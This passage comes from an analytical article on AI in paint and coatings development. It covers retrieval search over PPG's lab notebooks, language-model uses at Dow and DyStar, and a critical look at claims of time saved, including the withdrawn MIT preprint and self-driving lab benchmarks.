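Here q · p is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a chemist asks, "Has anyone replaced Oxsol with acetone in a clearcoat, and why did it fail?" Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let the question be (3, 2, 0), a notebook entry about a failed acetone clearcoat (2, 2, 1) and a safety instruction for storing acetone (2, 0, 3). The similarities are

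notebook entry: (6 + 4 + 0) ÷ (√13 × √9) ≈ 0.92

safety instruction: (6 + 0 + 0) ÷ (√13 × √13) ≈ 0.46.

The notebook entry ranks first, although the safety instruction is also about acetone.

Vectors are less reliable for product codes. To an embedding model, DC7020 and DC5050 may look almost the same, while a chemist needs the right one. Many systems therefore add a keyword search such as BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is roughly

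ln(N / n)

where N is the number of passages and n the number that contain the word. In a collection of 12 million passages, a product code that appears in 1,200 of them would have a weight of 9.2, while "clearcoat", if it appears in 1.2 million, would have a weight of only 2.3.

Finally, the software gives the language model the question and the best passages, perhaps ten or twenty, with instructions for writing the answer. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) describes a system that follows all these steps for published papers on a set of candidate materials. The system labels each passage with its source and page, and finds passages by combining BM25 with vectors. Its instructions require the language model to cite a page for every statement and to say when the papers do not report something.

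A good answer to the acetone question might be, to invent an example, that a 2012 trial replaced half the Oxsol with acetone and the film popped in the oven. The answer would link to the notebook page so the chemist could check the resin, the film thickness and the bake.

### What a search cannot calculate

A tool like this finds what people tried and, if they wrote it down, why it failed. It does not calculate how an untested formulation will behave. PPG uses the predictive models in its digital twins for that.

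In the invented batches tabulated earlier, a clearcoat with 25 percent fast solvent had a gloss of 89, and one with 33 percent had a gloss of 81. If a chemist asks what gloss 29 percent would give, the search can return both records. A predictive model can estimate a gloss of around 85, and a Gaussian process also gives a typical error. A language model given the two records might output "about 85" too, but it would be guessing from the text. Nobody knows how far off such guesses tend to be unless someone has tested many of them against real panels.

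Researchers who test language models need to distinguish predicting a result from looking it up. *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* has separate questions for calculations, where the model receives the numbers it needs, and for predictions of how a material will respond under stated conditions. The benchmark removes the works its questions came from before the models search the collection, because a model could otherwise get a "prediction" right by finding the published result.

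The notebooks can contain information that a predictive model lacks. A table of results might list a gloss of 81, while the chemist's notes mention that the spray booth was unusually hot that day. Notes may also describe failed batches, which tend to be missing from training data, and chemists could use a search tool to find those descriptions. PPG has not said whether it uses Knowledge Navigator this way.

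### Missed, outdated and unsupported answers

A search can miss a relevant report because the author used different words, the scan is poor or the passage ranks just below the cutoff. How much this matters depends on the question. Suppose five reports describe failed acetone clearcoats, and the search has an independent 80 percent chance of finding each. It will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough to warn the chemist. But it has only a 33 percent chance of finding all five, so it is unreliable for counting failures or learning whether acetone ever worked. If only one report exists, there is a 20 percent chance that the search misses it and the chemist repeats the experiment.

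Giving the language model more passages reduces this risk. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (2025) measured the effect with 1,932 expert-selected questions covering six sources of chemical knowledge. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages retrieved, so going from 5 passages to 10 should help about as much as going from 10 to 20. A tool that retrieves only a handful is therefore less accurate than it could be, though each further gain of the same size requires twice as many passages. The trend may be weaker in a company archive, where many of the extra passages could be near-copies of the same report. PPG has published no accuracy figures for Knowledge Navigator.

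Some questions, such as those that span several materials, need a different method. The system in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* answered these from a summary table that people had checked by hand, with each entry supported by a quotation from the original paper. A paint company could do the same for the comparisons its chemists make most often, but checking such a table for half a million reports would be an enormous job.

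Outdated reports are harder to spot because they can match the question perfectly. An old PPG report might recommend Oxsol for a low-VOC clearcoat, and cosine similarity doesn't account for the report's date or the later ban in Los Angeles. The software can store the date of each passage and favour recent ones. Paul Snowwhite, who runs the materials company Applied Molecules, told the same panel that data from ten years ago matters less than data from the last year or two. That is surely right for regulations and raw-material prices, but less so for failed experiments, because a solvent such as acetone still evaporates at the same rate.

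The language model can also add claims that the passages do not support. *Skill-Contracted Agents for Evidence-Aware Materials Literature Analysis* (2026) describes a system that restricts the model to the retrieved evidence, because the model's own memory often contains outdated or unsupported claims. If the evidence is thin, the answer has to reflect that. Such rules help, but a model can still cite a real page that does not support its claim, or leave out the conditions of a test. For example, solvent pop in a thick film baked at 140°F does not prove that a thin, air-dried film would fail. The chemist therefore has to read the original.

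Access restrictions also create gaps in search results. If the tool hides a report from some users, two chemists can ask the same question and get different answers, and "no record found" may only mean that the user isn't allowed to see the record. PPG still needs the restrictions because some of its data belongs to customers or is covered by non-disclosure agreements. At the 2025 panel, a PPG representative in the audience said the company would not use "something like ChatGPT" on such data, and asked the speakers how they protected theirs. A private tool with access controls is one way to address that concern, and PPG launched Knowledge Navigator soon afterwards.

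### Which tool found the clearcoat

Chemical Processing calls Knowledge Navigator the key tool for identifying the formulation of DC7020, but PPG launched the clearcoat months before it launched the tool. This conflict has several possible explanations.

PPG may have used an early version of the tool to find the recipe. Going by the dates in the article, PPG would have had only a few weeks between the start of autumn and an October launch to connect several repositories and set up access rights, so the work probably began earlier. But a version that helped find the recipe would have had to exist well before May and do a different job from the one Moquin describes.

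PPG may instead use the name for a broader platform that now includes its formulation models. The magazine would then be right about the platform, but its date would apply to only one part. Moquin's description is evidence against this, because it mentions only a system for drawing on company records, not one that generates recipes.

A third possibility is that Knowledge Navigator helped with the second clearcoat, and the magazine mistakenly credited it with helping on the first. The dates would fit, because the second project was still underway in 2026. However, the article also credits "the model" with choosing the resins for the second clearcoat, and links that model to the digital twin.

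The magazine most likely described two separate tools as one. The sentence about the "key tool" is not a quotation, and the article does not attribute it to anyone at PPG. Later in the article, PPG's staff describe models that generate formulas, which are much better suited to finding a recipe than a search tool is.

A language model may still have helped, for example by finding old test results, but DC7020 is not good evidence that language models can design coatings.

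### Language models at Dow and DyStar

Other coatings companies use language models for different jobs. *AI-Powered Coatings* (Liew, Wang and Killian, 2026) describes how researchers at Dow, which supplies ingredients to paint makers, use them to turn painters' comments into scores.

In one study, a painter rolled paints with different rheology modifiers (additives that control how a paint flows) onto drywall and commented on thickness, noise, appearance and ease of application. Dow filmed about 160 videos of two to five minutes each. A language model sorted the comments into categories the researchers had defined in its instructions and rated the paint in each category. The researchers averaged the ratings to find the best additives. An expert who assessed the paints manually reached the same conclusion.

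That check is encouraging but limited. Liew and colleagues report agreement only on the overall result, and a model could misjudge many individual comments and still pick the right winner. A simple average also gives a complaint about a noisy roller as much weight as one about a poor finish. The model probably saved only a modest amount of time here, because the videos total between 5 and 13 hours, though transcribing and interpreting them would take longer. Consistency may be the bigger benefit, since researchers had previously interpreted similar remarks differently.

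Dow's second study was a blind trial in which four professional contractors compared experimental paints containing Dow binders with commercial paints. The language model picked out phrases such as "better than" or "not as smooth as" and converted them into scores. All the published scores for the two test paints were below 0.5, which Dow treats as no meaningful difference, so Liew and colleagues concluded that the paints performed about as well as the standard. But a trial with four contractors could easily miss a real difference, and Dow set the threshold partly by expert judgement.

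The method could be useful to PPG, whose archive includes many written reports. A language model that turns notes such as "slight orange peel near the edge" into numbers would fill in missing columns of a formulation table. The predictive model would then be trained on the language model's errors as well as the chemists' observations, so someone would need to check a sample of the scores against the original notes.

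DyStar, a maker of dyes and additives, used a language model to suggest new molecules. Its chemists had spent nearly a year trying to develop a silicone defoamer, an additive that removes bubbles from paint, and repeatedly reached dead ends. A senior leader then brought in a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for polymer chemistry. Bryan Haltom, a DyStar business manager, told the 2025 panel that the synthesis chemist began generating structures "he never would have arrived at otherwise". Within four months, Haltom said, the company had some of the best candidates he had ever seen.

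This is a more ambitious use than PPG's search tool, and closer to what people imagine when they hear that generative AI invented a product. But the evidence is one manager's account. PCI's report of the panel, produced with AI assistance, includes no test results for the candidates and no indication that any has become a product. The year of failures may also have helped, because by the end of it the chemists knew many structures that did not work.

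DyStar also fed its experimental results back into its custom GPT, so later suggestions could build on what had worked in the laboratory. If the GPT ran on a public service, DyStar was sharing unpublished chemistry with an outside company, the risk that the PPG representative had raised. Applied Molecules avoids this risk by using public AI tools only for published information and keeping its own research in a private system.

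## How much time AI saves in product development

The Journal, as quoted by NAM, says AI lets manufacturers "speed-run" a process that can be a "deliberative slog". *Transforming Customer Responsiveness* (2026), a white paper from the formulation software vendor Citrine Informatics, promises recommendations "in days rather than months". That claim applies to a supplier's technical staff choosing a suitable formulation for a customer, which is a much narrower task than developing a new paint, testing it and putting it on sale.

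Researchers have fairly good evidence that software reduces the number of experiments needed to find a good recipe. They have much less evidence on how many weeks this saves over a whole project, and no paint maker appears to have published a timed comparison.

### Which steps the software shortens

A coating project has roughly six steps. Chemists search for candidate recipes, mix and spray them, test the panels in the laboratory, and put the best ones through weathering tests. The company then scales the recipe up to factory batches and gets approval from customers or regulators. Predictive models mainly speed up the search. Ece Karaarslan, an engineer at Citrine, says in *Low-VOC and AI* (Bauersachs, 2026) that data analysis now takes less than an hour and that "experimental capacity is the rate limiting factor".

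The table shows a hypothetical 40-week project. In the second column of figures, software cuts the search from eight weeks to one. In the third, it also halves the number of rounds of mixing and laboratory testing.

| Step | Without software (weeks) | Faster search | Faster search, half the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for recipes | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixing and spraying | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Laboratory tests | 8 | 8 | 4 |
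| Weathering | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Scale-up | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Approval | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 33 | 27 |

The faster search saves 7 weeks, or 17.5 percent of the project. In general, the share of time saved is

p × (1 − 1/k)

where p is the share of the project that the step used to take and k is how many times faster it has become. Here p is 0.2 and k is 8. Even an instant search could save no more than 20 percent, because the other 32 weeks would remain.

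Halving the rounds of testing brings the saving to 32.5 percent. Bem, PPG's technology chief, writes that the company's digital twins reduce the number of iterations needed to reach a viable product, but that such tools "do not replace physical testing". He does not say how many iterations they save. The potential saving is large if Dow's description of the work is typical. In *The truth about digital formulation*, a 2024 Dow marketing paper, Wu writes that developing a formulation can take weeks or even months and hundreds of test samples.

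Weathering is the hardest step to shorten, because the test takes twelve weeks in a cabinet however the team found the recipe. A failure at this late stage also sends the team back to the search. Suppose 30 percent of recipes fail. The average project then takes about 54 weeks without the software and 44 with its faster search, a saving of 10 weeks. But if the software's recipes are less familiar and 40 percent of them fail, the average rises to 50 weeks and most of the saving disappears. Above a failure rate of about 45 percent, the project with the software would be slower. PPG says its models have led it to unfamiliar formulations, so the time saved depends heavily on its failure rate in late tests, which the company has not published.

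### The other companies in the Journal's article

The Journal's account covers several manufacturers, including PPG. According to kendoble, Procter & Gamble uses AI to generate new scent blends for body wash and laundry products. Some automated summaries of the article attribute the scented soap to PPG, presumably because "P&G" and "PPG" look alike.

According to The Next Web (2026), Procter & Gamble says it used AI to screen tens of thousands of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, for a Pantene shampoo. It drew on an internal formulation database with more than 8,500 entries. This is the same kind of search as PPG's, on a comparable scale, but the number of peptides screened doesn't show how much sooner the shampoo reached shops. NAM quotes the Journal as reporting that 3M used AI to create a sanding disc that "optimizes dust collection and grinding performance", but this description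 doesn't show how long development took either.

In kendoble's version, Mars redesigned a gum bottle with thinner walls, cut development time by about 40 percent and saved 246 tons of plastic. Ansys (2024), an engineering software company, published the same two figures in a press release almost two years before the Journal's article. In the release, Mars researchers report cutting development time by "up to" 40 percent, and the 246 tons are plastic that Mars no longer had to buy for testing. The release covers packaging in general and does not mention AI.

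The software simulates physics. In Packaging World's *Mars' Digital Package Modeling Cuts Waste, Time to Market*, an Ansys manager says it uses finite element models, which divide an object into small pieces and calculate the forces on each. Engineers can then see how well a virtual bottle withstands being dropped or stacked before moulding a real one. Mars might have added machine learning to the gum bottle project later, but the matching figures suggest that the 40 percent came from simulation, which aerospace and car companies have used for years.

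Mars's figures have also become more impressive with retelling. In June 2026, a Mars representative told Technology Magazine (2026) that Ansys simulation had reduced packaging development time by 40 percent and "eliminated" more than 240 tonnes of plastic. The representative left out the earlier "up to", so what may have been the best result of any project now reads like the usual one. Readers would also probably assume that the plastic was saved by making the packaging on shelves lighter.

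Even the original 40 percent is a poor guide to the savings in paint development. Engineers can replace many physical tests of a bottle with a simulation because they know the equations for stress in a plastic wall. There is no such equation for gloss, so paint developers using a model trained on past test panels have to spray and test new panels more often.

Stepan, which makes ingredients for detergents and other products, is closer to PPG's line of work. According to Citrine Informatics' *Stepan's Journey with materials informatics* (2025), Stepan's targets for its first year with Citrine's software were five "technical wins" and 20 projects at the stage where the software proposes candidates. It has achieved the five wins, including a liquid dish detergent. In an August 2026 webinar hosted by Citrine Informatics (2026), Stepan's leaders discussed how digital tools can shorten development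 cycles.

Setting targets in advance is better than picking out successes afterwards, and five wins suggest that the software is useful for more than one kind of product. But the account comes from the vendor, and the targets measure the number of projects rather than the time saved. Stepan's chemists would presumably have had some wins that year without the software, and a technical win may still be far from becoming a product on sale.

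### The 48 percent figure

Wu's paper for Dow credits researchers at the University of Maribor in Slovenia with finding that a digitalised laboratory cuts the time needed to create a new formulation by almost 48 percent. The source is *Digitalizing the Paints and Coatings Development Process* (Kern, Krhač and colleagues, 2019), which simulated both a digital and a traditional laboratory rather than timing real ones.

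Kern and colleagues interviewed staff at small and medium-sized paint companies about every step of product development, from the first idea to the final documents. For each step they combined an optimistic, a most probable and a pessimistic time:

expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most probable + pessimistic) ÷ 6

A test that usually takes 20 hours, but can take as few as 10 or as many as 60, would have an expected time of 25 hours. A model of the existing process combined these expected times with estimates of how often a project has to go back to an earlier step. Its output matched what the companies had achieved.

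They then modelled a new process around a prototype tool called Allchemist, an online database of raw materials. In the traditional process, a company works out a paint's hazards and price only after testing it in the laboratory, and has to start again if either is unacceptable. With the tool, the chemist checks both first and tests only the formulations that pass.

| Activities | Old process (hours) | New process (hours) | Saving |
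|---|---|---|---|
| Those the tool affects | 2,469 | 743 | 70% |
| All others | 1,384 | 1,275 | 8% |
| Total | 3,853 | 2,018 | 48% |

At eight hours a day, the old process takes a little over two working years and the new one a little over one. Checking hazards and prices first makes sense, since there is no point in spraying a paint that is too expensive to sell. But the tool only looks up hazards and adds up prices. It does not predict gloss, hardness or drying time, so it has little to do with how PPG uses AI. A company that already does these checks before mixing anything, as PPG probably does given its size, would save much less.

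Kern and colleagues acknowledge that their time estimates may be wrong. They argue that the errors cancel out because both simulations use the same values, but this is only partly true. If the steps that the tool affects took 1,500 hours instead of 2,469, the same percentage reductions would save 40 percent of the total. The bigger assumption is that a complete database exists. At the time, most suppliers published their data only as PDF safety sheets, which software could not easily use. The team checked the new process at one medium-sized company and found that the results agreed with the simulation, but the company had a limited local database and was using the tool to help prepare safety data sheets.

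The study, which Kern and colleagues conducted in 2018, makes a reasonable case that paint companies wasted a lot of laboratory time then, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Allchemist has promoted the findings on its blog, and Wu uses them in a paper that recommends Dow's own digital platform, a different product that the Maribor researchers had not studied.

### The study MIT disowned

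*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a preprint posted in November 2024, seemed for about six months to offer much stronger evidence than company anecdotes, which lack a comparison group. It reported large gains after a company gave an AI tool to the scientists in its materials laboratory, and it appeared to compare scientists who had the tool with others who did not have it yet. The author was a doctoral student in economics at MIT.

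MIT disowned the paper in May 2025. According to the university's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), a confidential review left it with "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn and informed the journal that was considering it. The author is no longer at MIT. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, had raised concerns about it. They said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion.

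The withdrawal means that the best-known figures on whether AI helps materials scientists cannot be used as evidence, and neither can any forecasts that depended on them. It does not show that AI fails to help. As Acemoglu and Autor noted, researchers had already discussed the paper extensively, so its numbers may still appear in articles that do not name it. Most of the remaining evidence comes from companies and their vendors, whose accounts lack a comparison group, and from laboratory studies, which have one but measure experiments instead of time.

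### Fewer experiments, compared with what?

The best summary of the laboratory studies is by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*. In a self-driving lab, software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. Adesiji and colleagues measure the benefit with an acceleration factor,

AF = experiments needed by the reference method ÷ experiments needed by the software

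where both methods have to reach the same level of performance. An AF of 6 means that the software needed one sixth as many experiments. That was the median of the values they collected, which ranged from 1.3 to 100.

Most of these studies compared the software with random sampling, which no paint chemist uses, so a sixfold reduction in experiments (an AF of 6) may overstate the gain for a paint laboratory. If experienced chemists need only a quarter as many experiments as random sampling does, software with an AF of 6 against random sampling has an AF of only 1.5 against the chemists.

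Few studies compare software with people. In one simple task, choosing a single synthesis temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed 10, an acceleration factor (AF) of about 1.3. The review also lists a study of electrolytes in which random search apparently beat people by the same factor, so experts may not always do much better than chance.

The most informative comparison was between 50 expert chemists and 50 runs of a Bayesian optimiser. Each tried to raise the yield of a chemical reaction by adjusting conditions in a ten-dimensional space. Researchers had already done the experiments, so all choices could be scored against the same data. In the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15 percent higher. By the fifteenth, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

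This result fits PPG's description of its work, in which chemists narrow the search and software explores the remaining options. A project that can test only five panels might do better to rely on an experienced formulator. PPG's models may avoid the optimiser's slow start because they begin with years of company data, whereas the optimiser had to learn about the reaction as it went along. But the optimiser only had to improve a reaction's yield, while a clearcoat has to pass many tests at once.

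Adesiji and colleagues also find that the software's advantage in performance over random sampling peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable. For a clearcoat with nine ingredients free to vary, that would be 90 to 180 experiments. With more experiments, the advantage slowly shrinks.

The published results probably make the software look better than it is. Adesiji and colleagues searched for studies of self-driving labs and found 111, but only 40 percent compared the system's performance with anything, and researchers with a disappointing system have less reason to run a comparison. Counts of experiments also tend to leave out those needed to set up the system.

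Set-up time matters for PPG too, because its team spent several years on the digital twins. If five people worked on them for three years, that took about 750 person-weeks. If the finished models then save a team of three 7 weeks per project, or 21 person-weeks, PPG needs about 36 projects to recover the time. That is achievable with PPG's range of products, but the first clearcoat would be a poor example of time saved.

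Vendors quote similar reductions. *Machine Learning in Materials and Chemicals Design* (Whitehead, 2025), a presentation for the software company Intellegens, advertises 50 to 80 percent fewer experiments, or an AF of 2 to 5. In the invented 40-week project, mixing and laboratory tests take 12 weeks. If that time fell in proportion to the number of experiments, the company would save 6 to 10 weeks, or 15 to 24 percent of the project. The real saving would be smaller, because when a laboratory tests panels side by side, testing five instead of ten does not halve the time.

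### A comparison from the coatings industry

Perstorp, a Swedish chemicals company, has come closest to a published comparison in coatings. It wants to disperse alkyds, which are resins made partly from fatty acids, in water as tiny droplets so that paints need less solvent. The droplets tend to merge or separate in storage, and an emulsifier that keeps one alkyd stable may fail with another.

Tzortzi, Jansfelt and colleagues describe the work in the July–August 2026 issue of CoatingsTech. They followed the usual cycle of using a model to propose formulations, testing them in the laboratory and retraining the model on the results. A successful formulation had to form an emulsion, start with droplets of the right size, survive accelerated ageing in heat and keep its droplet size afterwards. The project began with 24 alkyds and about 50,000 possible combinations of resin, emulsifier, temperature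 and degree of neutralisation. It later grew to 48 alkyds and about 100,000 combinations, of which the team tested 500.

The 500 experiments cover only 0.5 percent of the combinations, but a more useful comparison is with what people would have found in the same number of experiments. Ioanna Tzortzi says in European Coatings' *AI transforming resin development in coatings* that Perstorp tested the model against a human-led approach, and that it showed "significant gains in resource efficiency and material discovery". The interview gives no figures. Perstorp is a partner of Citrine and uses its software for the alkyd project, so it is not a neutral source.

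Tzortzi describes AI adoption as "uneven and exploratory", with coatings manufacturers more curious than eager to buy. They want credible success stories that show what AI adds to traditional trial and error, which suggests that convincing ones are still hard to find.

### Laboratory capacity, data and judgement

Karaarslan's remark about experimental capacity deserves some weight because Citrine sells the analysis, and she is telling customers that analysis is no longer what slows them down. If a laboratory can make and test 20 formulations a week and its chemists already have 20 reasonable ideas a week, software that offers 2,000 saves no time unless its best 20 are better than the chemists' ideas.

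A company can also buy more testing capacity. Kern and colleagues describe a robotic system at the chemicals company Evonik that mixes, applies and tests coatings, and can prepare 120 samples in 24 hours. They add that choosing the right things to test matters more than testing quickly. Robots and AI models complement each other, since a fast robot uses up good ideas sooner and a good model needs test results to learn from. Neither shortens outdoor exposure tests, such as a year in the Florida sun.

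Scattered data also slows development. Özlem Ünlü Işık of Kansai Altan told López that valuable know-how used to be confined to individual laboratories, project teams or even particular researchers. When one of those researchers retires, a colleague may have to repeat their work. Shared records can prevent this, but estimates of the time AI saves rarely include the work of compiling those records.

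In *Why AI makes human judgement more valuable in coatings* (López Arauco, 2026), Evripidis Tsaousoglou, the technical manager of a paint factory, describes different savings. He says AI greatly speeds up his searches of technical literature, comparisons of document versions, checks for new regulations and first drafts of reports. It already does parts of his job faster than he can, he says, and sometimes better. But he also cites a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people, in which 56 percent said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The survey covered all kinds of jobs, so it is weak evidence about paint in particular. Still, saving an hour on a report doesn't help if an error in it leads the laboratory to spend a week working with the wrong solvent.

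### What PPG's chemists still do

PPG's chemists decide what the coating has to achieve, set limits on the search, choose among the candidates, and make and test them. "We're still relying on the brilliance of our scientists," Daniel Connor told Chemical Processing. Keith Moquin said, "We will never get away from people. What we do is too complex." Staff repeatedly told the magazine's reporter that AI is not replacing workers. A company would probably say this to a visiting journalist anyway, but it is consistent with the division of labour they describe.

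Jun Deng, who leads PPG's work on refinish clearcoats, said that some newer chemists do not understand the value of AI, but that they gain confidence once they see results they can verify. She did not explain why newcomers have these doubts. One possible reason is that chemists who have not yet spent months on a failed recipe have less sense of how much a better starting point helps.

People who run chemical plants are warier. At a software vendor's conference in Houston, Jonathan Katz, executive editor of Chemical Processing, heard at least a few speakers and attendees sound cautious about AI, and some plant leaders reported less impressive results from it. They were from the chemical industry generally, not PPG's own operators. Katz thinks AI needs more measurable successes outside the laboratory before plant workers will trust it.

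The difference in attitude makes sense because mistakes do more harm in a plant than in a lab. When a model suggests a bad clearcoat, a chemist throws away a panel and learns something, but a bad suggestion in a plant can ruin tonnes of product, stop a production line or hurt someone. Researchers can also use a tool that is wrong most of the time, as long as it is right more often than their own guesses, while an operator running the same process every day needs it to be right nearly always.

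### What PPG could measure

PPG could answer much of this question by studying its own projects. The most convincing method would be to assign new projects at random to teams with and without the formulation models, and to record when each project started, when it produced an acceptable recipe and when the product went on sale. PPG would have to define these milestones in advance, since "about a year ago" is too imprecise for a starting date.

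The difficulty is that projects vary so much. Suppose they take 40 weeks on average with a standard deviation of 12, and the models save 7. The number of projects needed in each group is roughly

15.7 × (12 ÷ 7)² ≈ 46

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Few companies would run 92 development projects as an experiment.

A change in the number of laboratory tests per launch would be easier to detect, because the software should have a larger effect on it. If projects normally need an average of 200 tests, with a standard deviation of 80, and the models halve that average, about 10 projects in each group would be enough to detect the difference. PPG probably has these counts in its electronic notebooks already. It would need to include tests from abandoned projects, because otherwise a tool that led to quick successes and many expensive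 failures would look excellent.

PPG could start a smaller experiment next week. Its models and a group of experienced chemists working without them would each produce ten recipes for the same brief. The laboratory would make all twenty without knowing which came from the models. This would not show how many weeks the software saves, but PPG would need only twenty panels to learn whether the software's recipes are better than those of the chemists it is meant to help.
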